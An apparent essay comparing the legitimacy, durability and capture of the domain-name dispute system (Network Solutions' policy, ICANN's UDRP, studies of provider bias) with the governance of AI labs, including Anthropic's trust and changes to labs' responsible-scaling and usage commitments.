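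Consent means more when people can shop around for better terms. In *A Catalog of Critical Process Failures; Progress on Substance; More Work Needed*, a comment sent to ICANN in October 1999, Froomkin pointed out that some registrars already offered customers better terms than the planned UDRP, which would force them to stop.

Some people complained to ICANN that registrars' contracts let the registrar cancel a domain name at its sole discretion. ICANN's *Second Staff Report on Implementation Documents for the Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) replied that registrars had chosen those terms, and that if customers wanted better ones, some registrars should start offering them. ICANN was defending the cancellation terms by pointing to customers' freedom to choose, while removing that freedom for disputes by requiring registrars to use the same policy. A uniform policy was well justified,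 because cybersquatters would otherwise have gone to the most lenient registrar, but this justification doesn't depend on customers' consent.

AI users have more choice than domain holders, since the labs' policies differ. But a programmer who picks a model because it writes good code is not endorsing the lab's rules on political content.

### Network Solutions writes its own policy

Before ICANN existed, a company called Network Solutions registered nearly all the world's domain names under an agreement with the US government. Its 1995 dispute policy is the closest match in internet history to an AI lab's terms of service, because the company issued and applied the policy by itself and revised it when it wanted to.

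The most detailed account is Oppedahl's *Analysis and Suggestions Regarding NSI Domain Name Trademark Dispute Policy* (1996). Oppedahl practised law in the field and openly criticised the policy, so the account is more reliable on dates and numbers than on NSI's motives.

Registries had traditionally stayed out of disputes, only giving each side the other's contact details. In December 1994, a company called Knowledgenet sued Network Solutions and the holder of knowledgenet.com, and Network Solutions spent heavily on lawyers trying to get the case dismissed or moved. SAIC, a defence contractor, bought Network Solutions in March 1995. According to Oppedahl, SAIC's outside law firm then had to draft a policy that would give trademark owners less reason to sue. The same firm was the listed representative on more than 1,300 American trademarks and applications for its clients.

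Under the policy, which took effect in July 1995, a trademark owner could get a domain name suspended just by sending a letter stating that it owned an identical registered trademark. Network Solutions gave the domain holder 30 days' notice and then put the name "on hold", without asking whether the holder had infringed the trademark. Neither side could use the name until they settled or a court ruled. Yale University and the Yale lock company can lawfully share a name because nobody confuses them, but under this policy a trademark owner could shut down a domain name that it had no chance of winning in court.

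Roadrunner Computer Systems, an internet provider in New Mexico, received one of these 30-day letters. About 700 customers had email addresses ending in roadrunner.com. The company's president swore in court papers that it would lose a quarter of them if it lost the name.

By May 1996 Network Solutions had cut off only about 200 of the half million domain names it administered, but that count leaves out holders who gave up a name as soon as a trademark owner threatened to complain.

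A holder could stop the cutoff by producing its own trademark registration within the 30 days. Registration took a year or more in the United States, but Tunisia could register a trademark in time, so several holders rushed to get Tunisian trademarks. Network Solutions closed this loophole in September 1996, in the fourth version of its policy, by accepting only registrations older than the challenge.

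The other defence was to sue. For eight months nobody did, but between March and July 1996 six holders took Network Solutions to court. In five cases the company agreed before the hearing not to apply its policy. In the sixth, over clue.com, a Colorado judge ordered it to leave the name alone. The company had reduced its risk of lawsuits from trademark owners by taking on a risk of lawsuits from domain holders. Holders who could afford a lawyer had a good chance of keeping their names, whatever the policy's terms.

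Trademark owners were also dissatisfied. Walker (2000), in *ICANN's Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy*, supports Oppedahl's point that owners with weak legal claims could use the policy, but adds that it covered only names identical to a trademark. Microsoft, for example, could not have used it against microsoftsoftware.com.

A lab's lawyers have a similar incentive to protect the lab from whoever is most likely to sue or regulate it. The resulting rules aren't necessarily bad, since a ban on fraud, for example, protects both the lab and the public. But the Network Solutions case suggests that when such rules go wrong, they will harm people who cannot easily fight back. A lab may find it cheaper to ban an innocent user than to investigate, and a user with a $20 subscription is unlikely to sue.

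### The government asks for a broader process

*Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper, set out the US government's plan to hand the domain-name system to a new non-profit corporation, which became ICANN. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that issued the paper, had received more than 650 comments on an earlier draft. Most commenters wanted a cheap online procedure for trademark disputes, and most wanted the same procedure everywhere.

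The White Paper called on WIPO to run a "balanced and transparent process" that included people who owned no trademarks. It limited the task to cyberpiracy and left disputes between two parties with legitimate claims to the courts. It also expected that no single interest would dominate the new corporation, and that people affected by a decision could state their position, have it considered and appeal. The White Paper lacked the force of law, but it gave critics a public standard to hold ICANN to. Network Solutions' customers never had one.

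WIPO consulted widely and, as described earlier, narrowed its proposal after people objected, but it was not neutral. Its final report, of 30 April 1999, describes WIPO as an organisation that states founded to promote intellectual property protection.

ICANN's part went much faster. On 3 August 1999 its Provisional Names Council, an interim advisory body, sent the board proposals "as community consensus recommendations" (ICANN, 1999). On 26 August, at a meeting in Santiago, the board adopted a uniform policy. It told staff to base the text on documents that a group of about twenty registrars had prepared for a voluntary scheme. A committee of five people from trademark, business, registrar and non-commercial circles advised on the drafting. Staff published the draft on 29 September and allowed two weeks for comments.

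ICANN received 91 comments, counting duplicates, and changed the text in response to some of them. Staff added another email address for notifying a domain-name holder of a complaint. They also stated explicitly that registrars could not alter the policy without ICANN's approval, as the US Small Business Administration had asked.

Staff put off the larger requests, whichever side made them. Trademark owners wanted to win by proving either bad-faith registration or bad-faith use, rather than both. Non-commercial groups wanted stronger protection for legitimate uses. Staff conceded in their report that several of these ideas seemed to have merit, but they treated the policy as already decided and sent those ideas to another ICANN body for later study. The board approved the final text in October.

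### Froomkin's case against the claimed consensus

ICANN's contracts allowed it to impose a policy on registrars only if it had documented a consensus for that policy. Froomkin, who sat on the drafting committee, wrote that nobody who knew all the facts could claim there was one.

The names council's recommendations came from Working Group A. ICANN's rules required such a group to include a representative of every constituency, but Froomkin wrote that this one did not. The chair had promised Froomkin a place but never formally granted it, so Froomkin's dissents could be left out of the claimed consensus. The chair then wrote the report alone and gave members little time to comment. As far as Froomkin could tell, the names council endorsed the report without checking whether people agreed with it.

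The board made matters worse by starting from the registrars' documents, which had not come from any working group. Froomkin complained that their drafters had worked largely in secret, and that ICANN had posted notice of the idea only about a week before the Santiago meeting. Most outsiders could therefore comment on the main wording only during the two weeks in October. Everyone on the drafting committee was North American, and Froomkin doubted that any of them knew how the rules would work in much of the world.

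Froomkin called the draft "unquestionably an improvement over its predecessors". The draft guaranteed for the first time that a domain holder who lost could go to court. Froomkin also disclosed a personal interest, as an organiser of a service that hoped to become a UDRP provider.

The charge that the chair manipulated the working group rests on Froomkin's word. Much of the rest of his account is easier to verify, because ICANN's staff report says the same about where the text came from and how long people had to comment. In ICANN's defence, the report cites the support of WIPO, the names council and the registrars, but this doesn't show that the domain holders who would be bound by the rules agreed to them.

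### Whether wide use makes up for a poor start

Defenders of the UDRP can answer that people have accepted it since, because it is cheap and works, and trademark owners keep using it. *Evaluating the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (Kornfeld, 2000) called it quick and relatively inexpensive after about a year of cases, but left open whether it was fair. *Reinvigorating Human Rights in Internet Governance* (Zalnieriute, 2020) criticized the UDRP and called for an appeal procedure and disclosure of panelists' conflicts of interest, but also noted that people increasingly propose it as a model for other online disputes.

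This argument is reasonable for trademark owners, who choose to file and could go to court instead. Domain holders do not choose the UDRP, so the number of cases is weak evidence that they accept it.

Better evidence comes from the organisations that speak for likely respondents. The Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain name investors, joined WIPO in leading the 2025 review, which reported consensus on ways to update the UDRP. If these investors thought the policy was fundamentally illegitimate, they would probably have fought it instead. However, they are better informed than the average domain holder and better able to defend themselves.

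The review also revived the old argument about participation. Kleiman, who had served with Froomkin on the 1999 committee, joined other law professors and a lawyer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in objecting to WIPO's leading role. WIPO is paid to administer cases under the rules it was helping to review.

The UDRP seems to have earned a fair amount of legitimacy through its procedure and results, despite weak consent and rushed participation. It also benefited from replacing something worse. Network Solutions' policy gave domain holders a 30-day letter, while the UDRP gives them a chance to answer, an outside decider, published reasons and time to sue. Labs could try to earn acceptance in the same way, but people would need to see how they apply their rules. Critics cannot review a lab's account bans the way they can read UDRP decisions and count who wins.

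### Who writes the labs' rules

Neither Anthropic's users nor the people its models might harm have a vote on its usage policy. Anthropic may close an account without warning, so its users have less protection on paper than Network Solutions gave with its 30 days' notice, although a month's notice would make little sense for someone running a fraud.

The labs have experimented with public input, mostly on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the set it used to train Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, and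 changed some passages.

These exercises had small but real effects, and each company decided which suggestions to adopt. They covered what a model should say, but not which customers a lab should ban or when it should stop training a dangerous model. More recently, Anthropic has asked people to send in "their hardest questions about AI" and promised to show its work as it addresses them. This may lead Anthropic to explain its decisions better, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in them.

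A lab could easily do as much as ICANN did in 1999, when staff published a draft, listed every comment and explained in writing why they had rejected the main objections. Froomkin thought even that was inadequate, but it left a record that critics could use. The same process would suit safety frameworks especially well, since many of the people with informed objections work outside the labs.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

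Anthropic relies mainly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with the power to choose directors, to check the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that at first let them elect one of five directors and would later let them elect a majority.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust can appoint most of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the plans, adds that the seven founders' shares let them elect three directors. People who bought shares in the offering therefore have little say over the company's rules, and customers have none.

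In late October, the trustees were Neil Shah, a global-health expert who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national-security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Anthropic has said trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make it easier for them to support a costly safety measure. But existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic. The trustees are independent of shareholders but don't represent the public, and nobody outside can vote them out.

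The trustees influence the rules mostly indirectly, by electing directors and advising the board and management on risks. They have no vote on the usage policy, and unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the trust does not hear users' cases. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions, but calls the trust opaque. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October. Outsiders therefore could not check what it allowed the trustees to do or how someone might dissolve the trust.

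The trust also lacked a majority in October. It could fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three, and shareholders had chosen the other three directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Employees know far more than outsiders about whether the company keeps its promises, but they may have more to lose if it slows down.

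OpenAI's history shows that the legal power to choose a company's leaders may not be enough. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, gained the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. A safety committee of the foundation can also order the company to hold back a model. That is a more direct say over safety decisions than choosing directors, and it may matter a great deal if the committee is willing to use it. But at the time of the reorganisation the two boards had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors would largely have been overruling themselves if they overruled the company.

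## Durability: who can change the rules

A private rule is durable if it still constrains its maker when following it goes against the maker's interests. A rule's age is poor evidence of durability, because a rule can survive for decades when nobody with the power to change it has wanted to. A rule that its maker revises every few months may still stop the maker from doing something profitable.

The UDRP is so hard to amend that it still contains defects people have known about for years. AI labs' safety promises are too easy to change. A lab's own board can vote to drop one, perhaps just before keeping it would hurt the lab. Network Solutions was more like the labs, because it repeatedly rewrote its own dispute policy.

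### What it takes to amend the UDRP

ICANN updated the UDRP's procedural rules in 2013, but it has never substantially revised the policy itself. Changes go through the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for endings such as .com. The council has two houses. One represents registries and registrars, which have contracts with ICANN, and the other represents businesses, trademark owners, internet providers and non-commercial groups. A change has to get through these steps:

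1. The council votes to begin, which takes more than a third of each house or more than two-thirds of one.
2. A drafting team writes a charter that sets out what the review will cover.
3. A working group studies the policy and has to reach consensus on its recommendations.
4. The council and then ICANN's board vote on the recommendations, and a committee of governments can advise against them.
5. ICANN turns the recommendations into wording that registrars must follow.

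Starting a rule change is fairly easy, since a minority of each house is enough. Reaching consensus is harder, because trademark owners, registrars and domain investors can all join the working group, and any of them has a good chance of stopping a proposal they dislike.

### Fifteen years of deferral

In 2011, as it prepared to add many new domain endings, ICANN promised to review the UDRP. It wanted to first review the newer trademark protections it was creating for those endings. The council approved a charter for both reviews in March 2016. Philip Corwin, the council member who proposed the motion, pointed out in CircleID's *Charter Approved to Review All Rights Protections Mechanisms in All Generic TLDs* (2016) that the UDRP was the only policy of its kind that ICANN had never reviewed.

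The work on the newer protections took more than four years. ICANN approved the results in January 2022 but had not finished carrying them out by early 2026. The council put off the UDRP review three times, by 18 months in 2023 and by six months in both October 2024 and May 2025. The first delay was to let ICANN finish the earlier work, according to ICANN GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, a briefing for the committee of governments.

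The last of these delays ended in late 2025, but the council still did not begin the review. In February 2026 it listed the review among its potential next projects (GNSO Council, 2026). In March its chair, Susan Payne, told the board that the council had been "struggling for some time" to set priorities (ICANN, 2026). In June, members debated a trial system for scoring future projects, and one member called numerical ranking "a can of worms", according to the GNSO Council's minutes. The council's agenda for a briefing on 1 October covered three projects, none of them the UDRP review, so the review had apparently still not started.

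Corwin asked people in the ICANN community why, and reports their answers in the 2026 CircleID article *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM*. (MSM stands for the multistakeholder model, in which interested groups make ICANN policy and governments only advise.) Some remembered the first review as slow and unproductive. Others feared a review would make the UDRP less useful to trademark owners, or said volunteers already had too much to do. In April 2026 the organiser of a session on the subject could not find one registry or registrar representative willing to join a panel.

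Adjibi and colleagues add that the groups involved disagree about how serious the UDRP's problems are, partly because these groups have relied on anecdotes. Corwin thinks there is plenty of data, since WIPO alone has resolved more than 80,000 disputes, but Adjibi and colleagues had to train a language model to extract comparable facts from the decisions. They have published the resulting dataset, so the groups now have less reason to rely on anecdotes.

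The groups with the most influence over the UDRP also benefit from it. The policy keeps registrars out of trademark lawsuits, trademark owners win more than nine in ten cases, and domain investors depend on the protections it gives domain holders. Each group may prefer a policy with known faults to a renegotiation that could leave it worse off.

### A defect that panelists could not fix

Suppose a web designer registers a domain name for a client, with the client's permission, and keeps it after they fall out. The client will probably lose a UDRP case, because the policy requires bad faith in both registering and using the name, and the designer registered it honestly.

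One panel, in a dispute known as the Octogen case, tried to get around this requirement, but other panelists eventually agreed that its reading did not fit the text. Panelists could treat phishing as bad faith because the policy's list of examples was open-ended, but they could not change "and" to "or". Many managers of country-code domains have made that change in their own policies. WIPO-ICA (2025), the joint review by WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, reports that it seems to work fairly there and that the cases it would affect are relatively rare.

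The requirement that causes this problem, that complainants prove both bad-faith registration and bad-faith use, is also some of the best evidence that the UDRP is durable. Trademark owners asked ICANN to relax it in 1999. They are well organised, but 26 years later the requirement still stands. If the policy had been easy to amend, domain holders might have had much less protection.

Keeping the requirement has required little of ICANN, however. ICANN also promised to review the policy, which needed work from its own community, and it has left that promise unfulfilled since 2011. A lab's safety framework is more like that promise than like the UDRP, because the framework and the promise both state what an organisation will do itself.

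### A blueprint from outside

WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association tried to get the review moving by doing much of the preparation themselves. They assembled a team of 16 and consulted 28 other specialists. They published a draft in April 2025 and received 80 comments before issuing the final report on 2 December. The team sorted about two dozen topics by how much its members agreed and how much work a change would take.

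The team unanimously backed several small changes that it thought ICANN could make quickly. One would require registrars to email customers about a case, since someone who has never heard of WIPO may mistake its notice for spam. Another would require decisions to name any panelist who dissents. The members also agreed in principle on larger changes, but not on the details. These include an internal appeal, a faster procedure for some cases, and a way to retire a name permanently so that its owner can stop paying to renew it. They suggested exploring "and/or" for limited situations such as the web designer's. They saw no need to rewrite the whole policy.

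The team's unanimity is a weaker sign of wide agreement than it seems. Of its 16 members, seven were listed as panelists, four as lawyers for parties, and only one as a domain holder. The members know the system very well, but most also earn money from it.

Corwin calls the report useful but says that ICANN must not treat it as a blueprint. ICANN's bylaws put the GNSO council in charge of policy, and WIPO is not a member of the GNSO. If a working group adopted the report's proposals after a quick look, Corwin argues, the result would lack legitimacy and would encourage other groups to write policy in advance. WIPO and the association agree that the report is only a contribution. Corwin was the association's first lawyer and co-chaired the first review.

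The objection has some merit. People who had no say in the WIPO project could reasonably resent being bound by it, and WIPO earns fees from the cases. But ICANN's own process has not produced even the revised charter that the second review needs, and nobody has a say in that review until it begins. The project team's most practical suggestion may be that ICANN adopt each change once there is consensus on it, without waiting for agreement on everything else.

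ICANN can make narrow changes. In June 2026 its staff circulated marked-up drafts of the UDRP for disputes involving intergovernmental organisations, whose general immunity from lawsuits conflicts with a policy that lets the loser go to court. The drafts would let these disputes go to arbitration. ICANN's *IGO IRT*, an email to the group working on the drafts, mentions a compromise under which arbitration could begin before a panel's decision only if the organisation consents. Even this small change involved years of work and a dispute over timing.

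### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a promise the company had first made in 2023. Whatever its rivals did, it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. On 24 February, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with measures Anthropic plans to take by itself and more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry.

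Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so the public rules Anthropic had hoped for had not arrived.
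- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, which means it withdrew the promise before having to pause under it. Nobody knows whether it would have paused.

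A less demanding test provides some evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stronger protections, called ASL-3, that its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It says that the policy pushed it to develop better filters and that the cost was reasonable. In the same month, though, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Anthropic said the threats in question did not depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but a company risks less by setting a requirement if it can redefine that requirement just as it falls due.

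Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model, it will wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all such competitors have good protections, it will match them or wait until it can. Neither promise applies when a close competitor lacks good protections, which is when a unilateral pause would be most damaging. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

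Anthropic has revised the policy eight times in less than three years, including five times in 2026, but the number of revisions is a poor measure of its durability because not every revision has loosened it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time it built models at the level below. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

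### An outside assessment

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is on balance sympathetic to the revised policy. The reviewers preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not follow. They valued the new risk reports and published safety goals, although both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

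How serious the change is depends partly on what a promise is for. If a promise is a forecast of what a company will do, Anthropic was right to correct one it no longer believed. But people also make promises to make it harder to change their minds later, and a promise that a company drops when rivals press ahead does not serve that purpose.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's best-known promise lasted longer. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote on the company's blog that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute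 for binding law.

In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national-security work, such as improving cybersecurity with the Pentagon's research agency, fit its mission. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the new wording emphasized flexibility and legality. The deletion mattered because an army can use a chatbot to plan operations or sort intelligence without developing a weapon.

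Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

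OpenAI's clause is more candid than a promise that sounds absolute, and outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI makes the required announcement. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the other conditions. If several labs adopt similar clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their rules, and each could then cite the others as justification.

The labs cited competition between companies or countries to justify all these retreats except OpenAI's change on military use. Registrars have never been able to make that argument about the UDRP, because ICANN's contracts bind their competitors to the same policy. The UDRP's durability is therefore weak evidence of how long a lab will keep a burdensome promise that its rivals have not made.

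### How often labs keep their promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They graded 16 companies' public disclosures using a detailed scoring guide based on eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

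The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero if it published nothing about it, and firms have some reason to keep security measures secret. So the study is better evidence that outsiders cannot verify the promises than that companies are breaking them.

It also provides little evidence about durability in the strict sense. Many of the commitments, such as publishing reports on a model's abilities and limits, are fairly easy to keep. A high score on those would not show that a company would delay a profitable model.

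### Making retreat more expensive

A lab can't make a voluntary promise irrevocable, but it can make breaking or withdrawing that promise slower, more visible or dependent on someone else's agreement.

Advance notice is the simplest safeguard. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can come without warning. ICANN allowed two weeks for comments even in its rushed drafting in 1999. A month or two of notice would give employees, customers and legislators a chance to object while the old promise still applied. The lab might need an exception for emergencies, and it would have to explain afterwards why it had used it.

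Published change logs make a retreat easier to spot. Anthropic's log goes back to 2023 and lets outsiders easily trace the smaller changes described above. But the company writes its own entries. In the February 2026 entry, it calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation, but does not mention the promise to pause. The entry for the minor revision in April is longer. A useful log would list every commitment the lab had removed or weakened, in words that someone who had not read the earlier version could follow.

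Anthropic has also made violations of its rules easier to catch. Staff can report them anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. These measures help against secret violations, but they do not stop the board from openly changing the rules.

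Requiring outside consent could make a lab's rules more durable. Anthropic requires its trust to approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other labs' models are already dangerous. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove this requirement without the trust's consent. The trustees' power to choose directors may make this unlikely, but it is a less direct protection than a veto.

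A lab could let its board strengthen a safety commitment immediately but require an outside body's consent to weaken one. Many changes would be hard to classify, however. In July 2026 Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose redactions in its public risk reports, and in the same revision it stopped guaranteeing that all staff with ordinary clearance would see the reports in full. The outside body would need to judge such changes separately. Otherwise, the lab could bundle a weaker commitment with a stronger one.

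The body should also be small and have a deadline for its decisions. AI changes so quickly that some of today's tests will soon be useless, and a lab that needed agreement from every interested group to replace them might wait as long as ICANN has. If the body had 60 days to decide and the old commitment stayed in force until it approved a change, a lab could still repair a bad rule but could no longer drop an inconvenient one on its own. Some laws now penalize labs for breaking the frameworks they publish, but these laws don't necessarily stop a lab from rewriting its framework first.

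## Capture: whom the deciders depend on

Trademark owners may file UDRP complaints mostly when they are sure to win, so their high win rate doesn't show that panelists favour them. For example, any honest panelist would have transferred hiring-anthropic.com.

A regime is captured when it steadily favors a party that its rule-makers or deciders depend on. Showing capture requires evidence that the dependence exists and that it changed decisions. The dependence certainly exists in the UDRP, but researchers have disagreed since 2000 about how much it affects the results.

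### How the complainant's money reaches the panelist

A complainant pays the same fee whoever wins, so a provider gains nothing directly from a domain transfer. But it earns fees from future cases, and trademark owners choose which provider hears them. A respondent who thinks a provider is unfair cannot take the case elsewhere.

Providers appoint the panelist in single-member cases. A panelist who wants more appointments has a reason to please the provider, and the provider has a reason to appoint panelists whose records attract complainants. In *Rough Justice*, an early statistical study of the UDRP, Mueller reported being on WIPO's list of panelists but never being assigned a case except at a respondent's request, on a three-member panel. One critic's experience proves little, but it shows how a provider could influence results through appointments, without deciding any cases itself.

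A provider's most important customers are probably law firms. Adjibi and colleagues found that the busiest firm, Nameshield, had handled 2,631 cases, while the busiest complainant, Philip Morris, had filed 930. A firm with that much experience can learn each provider's habits. Someone defending a single domain name lacks that knowledge and cannot choose the provider in any case.

### Six busy panelists

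*Fair.com?* (Geist 2001) examined all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001. Complainants won 83 percent of cases before one panelist and 60 percent before three. Ninety percent of complainants chose the two providers whose panelists ruled for complainants most often. Geist called this forum shopping, which means choosing the decider to raise one's chance of winning.

Geist also found that the National Arbitration Forum, now called the Forum, assigned cases unevenly. Six of its 135 panelists decided 53 percent of its single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94 percent of those. The six decided 512 of 966 cases, according to Geist's announcement, which McCullagh (2001) sent to a mailing list. Random assignment would have given them about 43.

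A provider might rely on a few people for innocent reasons, such as their speed or experience, and it might also give them the easy cases. A follow-up paper, *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse* (Geist, 2002), allows a rough check. By February 2002, complainants were winning more than 95 percent of the single-panelist cases that the Forum's six busiest panelists decided. Across the whole Forum, they won 98 percent of undefended cases and 69 percent of defended ones. At those rates, complainants would win 95 percent of the six panelists' cases only if about nine in ten were undefended, but only 54 percent of all UDRP cases were. So either the Forum gave these panelists a very unusual set of cases, or they were friendlier to complainants than their colleagues were.

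The evidence against WIPO was weaker. Two panelists whom many people saw as sympathetic to domain holders had received none of its 1,629 single-panelist cases. But WIPO had more than a hundred active panelists, and with that many, some will get no cases whatever their views.

### The provider that closed

The Montreal company eResolution was the provider least favourable to complainants. In the first 621 decisions, according to Mueller, complainants lost 24 of 49 cases there, or 49 percent, compared with 19 percent at the Forum and 18 percent at WIPO. The company charged $750 for a case about one domain name, the same as the Forum and $250 less than WIPO. It still attracted only 7 percent of cases and closed in December 2001. Geist concluded that it could not compete with rivals that tended to favour complainants.

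But eResolution was also slow, taking an average of 55 days to decide a case, compared with 45 for WIPO and 37 for the Forum. Mueller found that slowness and a high loss rate both helped explain eResolution's small share, but that the loss rate mattered more. *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services* (Kesan and Gallo, 2005) found that speed mattered at least as much as bias in complainants' choice of provider. The company's closure is consistent with both explanations.

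When complainants won about as often at one provider as at another, they chose between them on other grounds. WIPO and the Forum had nearly the same win rates, and nationality best explained which one complainants chose. Americans brought 92 percent of the Forum's cases, while 77 percent of complainants from other countries chose WIPO.

Competition over speed may be no fairer to respondents than competition over win rates. Mueller pointed out that a provider takes longer if it weighs more evidence or gives respondents more time to prepare. A provider that hurries to please complainants could therefore make it harder for respondents to defend themselves, even if its panelists are unbiased.

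### What undefended cases explain

Critics immediately disputed Geist's findings. In a 2001 article, Donahey and two co-authors rejected the charge of forum shopping and called the UDRP "fundamentally fair, but far from perfect". Others objected that Geist had mixed defended cases with undefended ones.

That objection was reasonable. Mueller had found that respondents failed to answer in 34 percent of the first 478 cases, and that complainants won 98 percent of those undefended cases. If most such cases go to single panelists, complainants will win more often before one panelist than before three, even if every panelist is equally fair.

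Suppose 34 of every 100 single-panelist cases were undefended and complainants won 33 of them. To reach Geist's overall rate of 83 percent, complainants would need to win just under 50 of the other 66, or about 75 percent. If respondents defended every three-member case, undefended cases would then explain about 8 points of the 23-point gap. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different samples.

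Geist's follow-up tested the objection directly by leaving out the undefended cases, and the gap hardly changed:

| Cases | Complainants' win rate, one panelist | Complainants' win rate, three panelists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions to July 2001 | 83% | 60% | 23 points |
| Illustration, assuming every three-member case was defended | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Defended cases only, to February 2002 | 68% | 46% | 22 points |

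The illustration fails because some three-member cases are undefended too. A complainant can ask for three panelists, and the respondent may never reply. Leaving out undefended cases therefore lowered both win rates by similar amounts. Mueller's figures also suggest that 75 percent was too high for defended cases. Complainants won 162 of the 242 defended cases that reached a decision, or 67 percent.

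Undefended cases do not explain the gap, but it still may not be due to bias. The parties choose the size of the panel, probably not at random. The legal scholar Andrew Christie suggested that complainants ask for three panelists when they expect a close decision, and that respondents do so when they have a plausible defence. Adjibi and colleagues found that their data fit this view. If it is right, three-member panels hear more of the weak complaints, so complainants would win less often before them whoever the panelists were.

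Of the 446 respondents who had faced at least ten disputes, only 16 won most of them. Adjibi and colleagues looked at ten cases against these 16, and three-member panels had decided nine. These respondents may have asked for three panelists because they had good defences, or because experience had taught them not to trust a single panelist chosen by the provider. Separating the two explanations would require assigning similar cases at random to panels of one or three, which the UDRP's rules do not allow.

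Undefended cases are also not always easy ones. In *Success by Default*, Mueller (2002) found that known cybersquatters failed to respond 70 to 100 percent of the time, but that many people who seemed to have registered names in good faith also failed to respond. A respondent's ability to mount a defence affected the outcome more than anything else. Mueller proposed that complainants post a $1,000 bond, which would go toward the respondent's costs if the complaint failed.

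Undefended cases can bias panelists toward complainants even when the panelists don't depend on complainants for work. Complainants won all 20 of the decisions that panelists cited most often, and the respondent filed no defence in 16 of them. Panelists who rely on those 16 are following arguments that nobody opposed.

### What 90,153 decisions show

In the largest study of forum shopping, Adjibi and colleagues analysed 90,153 English-language decisions and found signs of it in 26,977 cases. That is about 30 percent of the total and 34 percent of the cases in which the complainant had a lawyer or other representative.

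The researchers examined these representatives instead of the trademark owners, most of whom file only once. Many representatives used the same provider every time, or all but once, and were not counted as forum shoppers. The rest were 218 firms that had switched from one provider to another and 291 that kept moving between providers.

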